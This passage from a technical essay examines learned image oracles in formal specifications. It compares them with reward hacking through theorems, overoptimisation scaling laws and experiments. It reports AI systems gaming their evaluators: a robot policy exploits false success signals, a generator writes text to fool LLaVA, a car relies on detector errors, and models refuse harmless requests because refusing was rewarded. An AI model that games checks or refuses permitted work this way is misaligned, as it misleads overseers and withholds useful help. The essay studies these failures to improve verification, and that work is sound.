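where E[V | …] means the average quality of the candidates that pass. With heavy-tailed error, strong selection ends up no better than picking a candidate at random. With light-tailed error, quality keeps rising as the threshold rises, provided that it has no upper limit. The reason is that a very high score needs an explanation, and when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the explanation is nearly always an error.

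A small change to the example gives a sense of scale. Let five of the 1,000 networks have some feature that adds 10 to the oracle's error, and leave the others as they were. The winner will almost certainly be one of these five. It will score about 11.6, of which only 0.8 is quality, compared with 2.3 before. Fooling the oracle badly on one network in 200 is enough to undo most of the benefit of selection. (The error here isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it has a single jump and then falls off normally, but with 1,000 candidates the effect is similar.)

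El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The theorem by Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed error describes the weak form. An oracle could produce the strong form if, for example, a car scored best by avoiding views in which the detector recognises stop signs, since that car would be worse than an average one.

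A common precaution in reinforcement learning is to penalise a policy for behaving too differently from the one it started as. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not help against heavy-tailed error. A policy can behave as before on nearly every attempt and produce an extremely overrated result on a few. If one attempt in 100 receives 1,000 more reward than it deserves, the average reward rises by 10. The penalty stays small because, with heavy tails, such results were not very rare under the original policy.

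The heavy-tailed case in these theorems doesn't strictly apply to CLIP, because its score is a cosine and can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the artificial images that outscored real paintings show that a bounded score can still have errors much larger than the differences between ordinary pictures' scores. An oracle that outputs only "yes" or "no" limits the pressure in a different way, because two networks that both pass on every picture get the same score.

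The theorems on selection also assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. The assumption is probably false for image oracles too, since small or covered signs are hard for both the oracle and the tested network.

### A robot that never assembles the nut

Recent work on robots shows how a learned image model's errors can shape a policy's behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation with rewards from Qwen3-VL, a general model that takes images and text. After each attempt, the model classified it as a success or failure from a video and a description of the task. The policy had no access to the simulator's record of success.

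On a task called Assemble-Nut, the predicted reward rose during training, but in five runs the robot never completed the task. The reward model often indicated success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to produce such situations. Policies trained on the simulator's true reward reached peak success rates of around 60 to 80 per cent on the benchmark's tasks, so the difficulty of the task alone does not explain the failure.

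Gumbsch and colleagues also measured the reward model's errors on another task, in which a robot has to pick up a can and place it elsewhere. They cut each of three expert demonstrations into clips that ended at successive moments, and asked the model whether the task was complete in each clip. The model labelled every completed task as complete, but it also labelled 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips as complete. They then used a second model to search for a better task description, with a strong preference for avoiding these false positives. With the new description, the reward model produced no false positives but recognised only 68.8 per cent of completed tasks.

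Policies trained with the improved descriptions did better, by up to 40 per cent on some tasks. So a reward model that missed almost a third of successes was more useful than one that missed none but had many false alarms. This makes sense because a miss withholds a reward the policy earned, which slows learning, whereas a false alarm gives a reward the policy can learn to collect without doing the task.

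For the stop sign rule, the harmful error is a missed sign, so tuning the detector to avoid false alarms would make the problem worse. Gumbsch and colleagues tuned their reward model that way, which was right for their case.

Not every task led to exploitation. Policies trained with the unimproved reward model solved some of the tasks some of the time. Most of the other learned rewards that Gumbsch and colleagues compared produced hardly any success, but this alone doesn't show that the policies exploited them, because a policy can also fail when its reward carries too little information to learn from. Assemble-Nut gives stronger evidence of exploitation because the predicted reward went up while true success stayed at zero.

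### Writing the number instead of drawing it

An image generator has even more freedom than a robot because it can present the oracle with any image. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the generator Stable Diffusion with feedback from LLaVA, which described each generated picture. A second program measured how closely the description's meaning matched the original prompt, and a closer match earned a higher reward.

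When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text that LLaVA mistook for the number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles with the words "sixx ttutttas" above them. CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses, has the same weakness to visible words. Pictures with scraps of lettering happened to earn more reward, so training made them more common, even though the generator had no instructions to attack LLaVA.

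The same scorer worked well with other prompts. When Black and colleagues asked for animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes, the pictures came to match the prompts much more faithfully. The generator probably found it easier to draw a bear washing dishes than to write a convincing sentence about one, whereas for counting prompts writing was probably easier than drawing. Optimisation raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and that may well be the intended behaviour.

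The training also made nearly all the pictures of animals more like cartoons or artwork, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that the generator had mostly learned such scenes from illustrations. In another experiment, the reward came from a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors. Its developers had trained it on 176,000 human ratings to predict how attractive a picture is. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, and the generator switched from realistic images to artistic drawings. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the user wanted, since artistic style would be a spurious cue for someone who wanted a beautiful photograph.

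Black and colleagues chose not to study such overoptimisation systematically, so the turtle example shows that it can happen but not how often it does. Their experiment also used an early version of LLaVA, and newer models may count better. The 2026 robot experiment is better evidence that the general problem persists.

### Concepts that satisfy the rules and mean something else

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. In a typical design, a network identifies concepts in a picture, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed set of rules derives an answer from them. Developers often train the whole system on correct answers alone, since labelling every concept by hand is expensive.

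Take a car whose rule is

pedestrian or red light → stop

with the car driving on otherwise. The network could learn to output "red light" when there is a pedestrian and "pedestrian" when there is a red light. "Or" doesn't depend on the order of its parts, so the car still stops in every case where it should. Its answers are perfect, it satisfies the rule, and both concepts are wrong.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls it a *reasoning shortcut* when a system gives accurate answers that comply with the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. The mistake appears when someone reuses the concepts in another rule. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light but has to stop for pedestrians. If its system had swapped the two concepts, the ambulance would stop at red lights and drive on towards pedestrians.

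More training data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a network sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their sum. If the training set contains only the pairs 2 and 5, with sum 7, and 3 and 5, with sum 8, the network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 4 and 5 as 4 and still get both sums right (3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 4 = 8). More pictures of these two pairs would not correct the error. A picture of 2 and 3 would reveal it, because the predicted sum would be 7 instead of 5.

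*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima of the training loss. The loss is as low for the wrong concepts as for the right ones, so optimising it better does not rule out the wrong ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) formalises this link between shortcuts and the optima of the loss. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) says that shortcuts can arise whenever the rules allow wrong concepts to produce the right answer. Replacing strict logic with a smooth loss, such as p · (1 − q), usually preserves these shortcuts.

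Developers can sometimes write enough rules to exclude every shortcut. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) worked out when a set of constraints leaves only one possible meaning for each concept. When different concepts must have different meanings, a necessary condition is that swapping any two of them breaks some constraint. The car's rule fails this test because swapping pedestrians and red lights doesn't break it, but the same swap would break the ambulance's rule if that were added. The paper also shows that passing the test is not sufficient. It gives an algorithm that adds constraints until no shortcut remains, but proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

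In systems prone to reasoning shortcuts, the concept detectors learn together with the rest of the network, so training can change what "pedestrian" means. But when CLIP is the specification oracle, it normally stays fixed while developers train or check the tested network, so its concepts can't drift in this way. The closest parallel to reasoning shortcuts is therefore the design with an alignment map, if developers keep training the encoder. The map and the caption vectors stay the same, but training can change which pictures the encoder sends to the "wheels" side.

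### Driving backwards through a red light

No published experiment seems to show the whole process, in which developers train a network against a formal specification containing a learned image oracle and the network ends up satisfying the specification through the oracle's errors. The evidence that this would happen is therefore indirect.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest case. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that records how far a policy has progressed through a task and determines the reward at each step. Its formulas contain conditions such as "the car has crossed a red light", and Li and colleagues trained neural networks to decide from the available images whether these conditions hold.

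In one of their simulated worlds, a car has to drive along a road, pick up a package and return home, passing a traffic light on the way. Its camera faces forwards, so the light is out of view when the car enters the intersection in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so a detector that has to output "yes" or "no" gives the more likely answer, that the car has not crossed a red light. The policy received an estimate of the reward machine's state computed from these answers. It often reversed through the intersection, even when the light was red, because this was faster than waiting.

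Policies that received probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers waited for green, so the task was not too difficult to learn. The difference in behavior came from how the detector's uncertainty was handled.

Probabilities caused a different failure in another world, where a robot has to clean a kitchen. Each chore has a one in three chance of being already done, but the robot can find out only by going in. One method treated the estimate at each moment as new, independent evidence. After t moments outside the kitchen, its probability that a given chore had been done was

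1 − (2/3)^t

which reaches 98 per cent after ten moments, although the true probability is still 33 per cent. The robot stayed outside and never did the chores. An earlier version of the work, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describes such methods as prone to "exploit errors in their own model".

The reward during training came from the simulator's true labels, so these are not clean cases of exploitation. The car lost reward, after a delay, for crossing a red light, and it could not gain any by misleading the detector. The experiment shows that a policy can come to rely on a detector's mistakes even when the true reward discourages it. If the detector had also determined the reward, the car would have earned the full amount every time it reversed through the intersection.

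Noise in the labels doesn't always lead to failures like these. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learned the reward machine from noisy labels, and their policies performed about as well as ones that used machines written by hand. A policy can't reliably exploit random noise, but the car's detector was wrong in a predictable situation that the car could create at any time.

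Developers could use existing methods to test directly whether training a network on the written rule changes its rate of hidden violations. They could train one copy with the rule and another without it, then compare the two on labelled pictures. The design of Mangal and colleagues would be a good starting point, with the encoder left free to change so that training could affect both the network's answer and the oracle's.

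## How far does the comparison with reward hacking hold?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the case for expecting a network to exploit an oracle's errors rests largely on a comparison with reward hacking, which researchers have defined formally and measured many times. The comparison explains much of the risk, but the two cases differ in several ways. Some of these differences make checking against an oracle safer than training on a reward model, and others make it more dangerous.

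### Matching the parts

Both methods use a trained model's output in place of a judgement that nobody can write down exactly, and most of their parts correspond.

| Checking against an oracle | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Reward model |
| Written property | Proxy reward, the score that training maximises |
| Intended property | True reward, which reflects what the designers want |
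| Tested network | Policy |
| Hidden violation | Bad output with a high score |
| Spurious counterexample | Good output with a low score |
| Vacuous pass | Reward that stays the same whatever the policy does |

The tested network is the weakest match in the table. A reward model usually scores something the policy has produced, such as an answer or a drawing, so the policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model misjudges. A tested network usually can't do this, because the oracle scores a picture taken by a camera.

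The exceptions are networks that share an encoder with the oracle and networks whose actions affect what the camera records next, as with the simulated car that reversed through the intersection.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its value under the proxy, where a policy's value is the total reward it earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ with

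J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy reward ranks π above π′, although π′ is better under the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If this proxy scores one plan above another, the difference is at least one room, and the kitchen can at most cancel it out, so the higher-scoring plan is never worth less to the owner.

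That stops being true if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, so its value is 0.5 under both rewards. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which gives it a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The attic policy is now worse under the true reward but scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. Over all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem allows both.)

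The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the dot product of the reward with a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Ignore any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, scale what remains to length 1, and call the results r₁ and r₂, with an angle θ between them. Now change the policy so that its list shifts slightly in the direction r₁ − r₂. The two values change in proportion to

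r₁ · (r₁ − r₂) = 1 − cos θ and r₂ · (r₁ − r₂) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is 0, the true value rises and the proxy value falls. The argument applies to any set of policies that allows a small shift in any direction. The policies within a fixed distance of the best possible value form such a set, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, so a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' lists do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition to correct the second theorem. It also derived the first theorem from a broader theory that covers learned models of an environment. For those models, even a finite set of policies gives no such guarantee, which matters to anyone who tests a network in a learned simulator.

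### One missed sign is enough

The theorem applies directly if developers score a network by the share of pictures on which the stop sign rule holds, because that score is an average reward. Suppose there are only two pictures, each showing a stop sign, and the oracle detects the first sign but misses the second.

| Network | Brakes at the detected sign | Brakes at the missed sign | Written score | Intended score |
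|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of the time | always | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | always | never | 1.00 | 0.50 |

B therefore ranks above A on the written score but below it on the intended score. False alarms also cause such reversals. If the second picture shows a red advertisement that the oracle misclassifies as a sign, a car that brakes every time at the advertisement but only 90 per cent of the time at the sign gets a written score of 0.95. A car that always brakes at the sign and never at the advertisement gets only 0.5, although it does what the rule's writers wanted.

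Unlike an average reward, a proof gives a pass or a fail, so a useful proxy can be imperfect and still safe to optimise. Suppose the oracle has false alarms but never misses a sign. A good network may then fail the check, but a bad one can't pass it, so no reversal is possible. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about averages, while a pass depends on the worst picture in the region.

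However, the definition can count two properties as unhackable even when a dangerous network passes the written one. Suppose the oracle misses some signs but has no false alarms. Every network that satisfies the intended rule then passes the written one, so again there is no reversal, and the two properties count as unhackable. But network B also passes, and the definition treats this tie between a safe car and a dangerous one as harmless. Even an oracle that outputs "no" for every picture counts as unhackable. For a pass-or-fail check, we need to know whether the written property implies the intended one.

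Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking, and that people had usually been able to avoid it in practice. A policy that would do a lot of good but scores badly on the proxy is not a danger, because training is unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds that earlier definitions of reward hacking fail to capture realistic cases, and proposes one based on proxies that correlate with the true reward.

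### Where the true reward peaks

The theorem shows that reversals exist, but not how much optimisation it takes to reach one. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

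In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, which for this method is

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values, the curve gives these results:

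| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Here the gain peaks at about n = 1,400 answers. Because distance grows so slowly with n, choosing from 60,000 answers loses only about 7 per cent of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

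For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger d than best-of-n for a similar effect, so comparing d doesn't show which method applies more optimisation pressure. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

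Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to answers drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on. A network that developers check on a fixed set of camera pictures can't cause this drift, because the pictures stay the same. Once it passes on all the pictures, its failure rate is at most the oracle's miss rate, however long training continues. So the falling part of the curve is a poor guide to this case. It is more relevant to image generators, cars that influence their own view and networks that share an encoder with the oracle.

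### What later work changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but the pattern also appears in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. As in the earlier experiments, the true score came from a model, here GPT-4, rather than from people.

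Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), which grows very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

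With the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as the square root (R² = 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form remains uncertain. The study fitted the height of the peak and not the decline after it, so it does not test the 2022 formula past the peak.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gain:

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy, σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. In this theoretical model, the permitted divergence should therefore grow only with log M. The model assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison between two answers gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do generalise to similar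 answers, and p captures this only crudely.

### Refusing without looking at the picture

Most of this research concerns text, but *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers models that work with pictures. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Given a picture and a question, the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A version with 235 billion parameters judged the results, so the reported rates include that model's errors.

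They describe three kinds of hacking. In *decision hacking*, the model refuses harmless requests because refusing is rewarded. In *evidence hacking*, it mentions objects to get the reward for visual evidence but doesn't base its answer on the picture. In *reward-form hacking*, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the picture shows.

Their simplest reward shows how a policy can succeed without looking. For a risky request, it gave 3 points for refusing and −3 for answering. For a harmless one, it gave −1.5 for refusing and 1.5 for answering. The training set had 234 risky and 415 harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would earn

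234 × 3 − 415 × 1.5 = 79.5

apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, while a model that answered everything would earn −79.5. Telling the two kinds apart would earn far more, but a model that was unsure would do better to refuse whenever the chance of risk exceeded one third.

With this reward, the judge classified 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's responses as hacking, and 18.3 per cent of the largest model's. A second reward also gave points for words that matched a reference answer, and the rates fell to 25.5 and 11.9 per cent. A third gave additional points for naming things visible in the picture, which it checked by matching keywords, and the rates rose slightly, to 27.7 and 14.1 per cent. The test set had only 320 requests, so the smallest model's increase is about seven responses, but the rate rose at all four model sizes.

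Yao and colleagues got a different result on questions about charts, where a large vision model, rather than keyword matching, checked the evidence. Hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, the same model also judged the final results, so the policy may have learned to satisfy that model in particular, which weakens this result as support for learned judges.

### Did training create the failures?

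A model may already fail on some pictures before reinforcement learning begins. To separate these failures from new ones, Yao and colleagues compared each response with one from the starting model and computed the *newly rewarded failure rate*:

P(new response is hacking | reward of new response > reward of old response)

In several settings, hacking was more common where the reward had gone up than it was overall. The researchers conclude that training actively created failures.

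The measure alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the old response also failed. Suppose 30 of 100 new responses are hacks, and the reward rose on 50 of the 100, including 20 of the hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 20 of 50, or 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent overall. But if the starting model had already failed on 15 of those 20 requests, training created only five of those failures.

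The judge's scores are separate evidence that training did harm. With the simplest reward, the smallest model's responses scored an average of 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on the judge's 0-to-10 scale. A more direct measure of new failures would count the pictures on which the old response was acceptable and the new one is not. Developers could count hidden violations the same way after training a network on a rule.

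### Three forces behind exploitation

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that three forces cause reward hacking. The first is compression, in which a score reduces many aspects of quality to one number and so gives the same number to outputs that differ in important ways. The second is amplification, in which training pushes the policy towards outputs that the score overrates. The third is co-adaptation, in which the policy and the evaluator change in response to each other and end up with the same blind spots. The hypothesis is a way of organising the evidence.

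An image oracle compresses even more, often to a single "yes" or "no", so a truck and a container by the motorway can get the same result. The oracle and the tested network could co-adapt if developers kept retraining the oracle on pictures the network got wrong, or if the two shared an encoder.

The survey also sorts exploitation into four levels: inflating superficial features, taking shortcuts in reasoning, manipulating the evaluator, and interfering with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests. Spurious cues such as road surface belong to the first level and have a clear counterpart in image oracles. A small classifier that outputs "brake" or "don't brake" has no obvious way to manipulate an evaluator, so the survey's more alarming cases apply poorly to it. Reward models also give high scores to meaningless text, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) show in *Fooling Reward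 Models with Gibberish*, much as CLIP does to unrecognisable images.

### An average forgives what a proof does not

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a policy can fail badly on rare inputs and still score well. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the second reward improved on the starting model by 0.22 points on average, yet did worse on 26.4 per cent of the requests. A proof, by contrast, must show that the property holds for every input it covers. If the network fails on even one picture in a million, and the oracle is right about that picture, the property is false.

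This strictness helps with the network's errors but makes the result more sensitive to the oracle's. The written and intended averages can differ by at most the share of pictures on which the oracle is wrong, because the two scores agree on all the others. If that share is 3 per cent and the written average is 0.99, the intended average is at least 0.96. But the claim that the car brakes at every sign is false if the oracle misses even one violation, although the proof of the written property remains valid.

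### Which errors come to light?

Spurious counterexamples can show developers where the oracle is wrong, but reinforcement learning has no step that reports such errors. If a reward model underrates a good answer, the policy tends to stop giving that answer.

This helps verification, but only with the less dangerous kind of error. With the stop sign rule, developers cannot tell from a long list of false alarms how many misses remain. The false alarms may even lead to more misses, if developers get tired of dismissing red advertisements and raise the threshold at which the oracle outputs "yes".

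Errors in a learned model are easier to notice in reinforcement learning. A policy that has found an error in its reward model tends to exploit it repeatedly, so people who look at its outputs will probably notice, as with the turtle pictures that contained misspelt numbers. A completed proof doesn't come with suspicious pictures to inspect. The hidden violations might be a few unusual signs among millions of pictures, so developers would have to search for them.

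### Does the pressure stop at a pass?

A policy can usually earn a little more reward, so training continues to optimize for it. But a property either holds or fails, so developers have no reason to keep optimizing once it holds. On the curve for best-of-n selection, this would be like stopping at the first acceptable score, possibly well before the peak.

How much a pass-or-fail check helps depends on how hard it is to pass. Suppose developers train networks with different random seeds until one passes, and one in n does. The distribution of passing networks then has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log n from the distribution of all the trained networks. For n = 1,000 this is 6.9, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 by score. So if passes are rare, a pass-or-fail check applies at least as much selection pressure as choosing the top scorer.

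Rare passes are also more likely to be false. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 networks satisfy both the written and the intended rule, and that the oracle's errors allow 2 per cent of the remaining 995 to pass. About 25 networks pass, and about 20 of them violate the intended rule. Developers who stop at the first pass would then get a bad network about four times out of five.

A pass-or-fail signal does not prevent reward hacking in language models either. Wang and colleagues describe training with automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or answer checks for mathematics. A checker that accepts any correct final answer also accepts a lucky guess with made-up reasoning, so training can reinforce guessing. The truck rule is meant to close this kind of gap by requiring wheels as well as the right answer, but it depends on the oracle identifying wheels correctly.

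### A certificate travels further than a score

People rarely treat a reward score as evidence that a system is safe. Developers use it for training and normally evaluate the finished policy in other ways. Skalse and colleagues regard learned rewards as almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

A proof is a form of validation, so a false one is harder to catch. A regulator or customer may see only the claim that the car brakes for every stop sign in the region, without the oracle's name or miss rate. They will probably trust that claim more than a high reward, so they may ask for less road testing. The proof justifies some of this extra trust, but it gives no reason to trust the oracle more than a reward model with the same error rate.

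## Can testing the oracle in advance show that it is good enough?

Developers can measure an oracle's error rate on labelled pictures before they use it in a specification. Such tests are good at exposing concepts that the oracle recognises poorly, but less reliable for showing that a network that passes the specification also satisfies its meaning. This is mainly because the tests use ordinary pictures, while hidden violations occur on the pictures that the network gets wrong.

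### Comparisons that ought to hold

Mangal and colleagues derived their 522 expected comparisons from the human labels in RIVAL10. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training pictures were labelled with it. For trucks, pairing the six relevant concepts with the 12 others gives 72 comparisons. They ran the validation twice, once with CLIP's own image vectors and once with vectors from the alignment map.

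The paper uses coloured grids without numbers to show how often test pictures satisfied the comparisons, and describes the rates as similar for the two kinds of vector. The model was weak on "text" with both kinds, which is odd because it recognises written words so readily. Perhaps a lorry with a company's name on it matches captions that contain the name better than captions that mention text.

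With CLIP's own vectors, only 37 of the 72 truck comparisons passed the 95 per cent filter that Mangal and colleagues applied before running the solver. "Text" appears in only 12 of the 72, so at least 23 of the comparisons that missed the threshold did not involve it. A comparison that passed could still fail on almost one truck in 20. For the mapped vectors, the filter may also have been too lenient, because Mangal and colleagues applied it to the same pictures they had used to fit the map.

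The validation also doesn't count false alarms, and it can record them as successes. Up to 30 per cent of truck pictures may lack the label "wheels", for instance because only the cab is visible, yet the test still requires wheels to outscore ears in them. RIVAL10 has concept labels for every picture, so the same data could show how often "wheels > ears" holds where no wheels are visible. Mangal and colleagues wanted a method that works without such labels, since most users won't have them.

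### Two per cent or 42 per cent?

The alignment map's R² of 0.786 is an average over a 512-dimensional space, but "wheels > ears" depends on only one direction in that space. If all directions varied equally and the map lost this one completely, R² would fall by 0.786/512, or about 0.0015, so a good R² is almost no evidence that the map preserves a particular comparison.

Mangal and colleagues argue that the map doesn't have to reproduce CLIP exactly, because developers can validate the mapped scores directly. That is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which pictures the developers use. The mapped and direct vectors gave different classes for the misclassified plane and ship, but those were only two examples. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues counted such cases in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test pictures,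 and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly from the pixels. On 61 of those 145, or 42 per cent, the mapped vector gave a different class from CLIP's and so was wrong.

Another of their experiments allows an estimate of the ordinary error rate. To test a method for locating faults, Hu and colleagues randomised some weights in the network's head, which made nearly all its answers wrong but left the encoder unchanged. Out of a test set of about 5,000 pictures, the damaged network misclassified 4,672 that CLIP got right. The mapped vector gave a wrong class on 101 of those 4,672, or 2.2 per cent.

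The mapped oracle was wrong about 2 per cent of the time on nearly the whole test set, but 42 per cent of the time on pictures that the original network got wrong. A developer who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate how often the oracle fails on the network's mistakes, where it is most needed. Both figures measure errors about classes, and the rates for concepts may differ.

### The brightness result

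Hu and colleagues report that their version of CLIP was 98.79 per cent accurate on unaltered RIVAL10 pictures but was not robust to changes in brightness, with a "robust accuracy" of 14.8 per cent. They give the second figure in a single sentence, without the range of brightness, the procedure or a definition of robust accuracy, so it is unclear how serious the weakness is.

The figure could be CLIP's accuracy at one extreme setting, or the share of pictures it classified correctly at every setting tried. The second standard is much stricter. If CLIP were right on 83 per cent of pictures at each of ten settings, and its errors were independent from one setting to the next, it would be right at all ten on only 16 per cent of pictures.

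Results on CIFAR-10-C make it unlikely that 14.8 per cent is the accuracy under a moderate change. CIFAR-10-C is a set of small pictures with standard distortions at five levels of severity, and its ten classes match RIVAL10's. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) reports accuracies of 87.5 and 87.3 per cent for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder at the second and third levels of brightness. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ViT-B/16, the type of encoder that Hu and colleagues used. Its accuracy fell from 90.1 per cent on undistorted pictures to "as low as" 37.92 per cent under the strongest Gaussian noise, so the strongest change in brightness presumably did less harm.

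With ten classes, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 14.8 per cent would be unsurprising on nearly black pictures, which people couldn't classify either. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes a better requirement, that a vision system's performance should not drop within the range of changes that leaves human performance unaffected. For the stop sign rule, developers would find out how far they can darken a picture before people start to miss signs, then count the oracle's misses within that range. The 14.8 per cent accuracy is a good reason to run this test before using CLIP at dusk, but it doesn't predict how many signs CLIP would miss.

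### What 3,000 correct answers establish

Suppose the oracle makes no errors on n pictures drawn independently from the same source. If its true error rate there were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, a tester can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

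Medical researchers use this *rule of three* when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that finding none doesn't prove the treatment harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the trial looked. The same question applies to the labels used to test an oracle, because a tired labeler may overlook the same half-covered sign that the oracle missed.

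The number n includes only pictures on which the error could have occurred. If 3,000 road pictures contain 30 stop signs and the oracle detects them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. An oracle likewise needs a separate limit on its error rate for signs at night, for distant signs and for each concept in the specification. RIVAL10's test set has 502 trucks, so a comparison that held on all of them could still have a true failure rate of 0.6 per cent.

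Some of this guarantee still holds after training, because with a fixed oracle that works from the pixels, failures can go undetected only at signs the oracle misses. If it detected all of 3,000 randomly chosen stop signs, and later signs come from the same source, it should miss at most about one sign in a thousand. But for a fleet that passes 10,000 signs a day, this still allows about ten undetected violations a day. Training on the rule mostly removes failures that the oracle can detect, so a low rate of detected failures would not show that undetected ones are rare.

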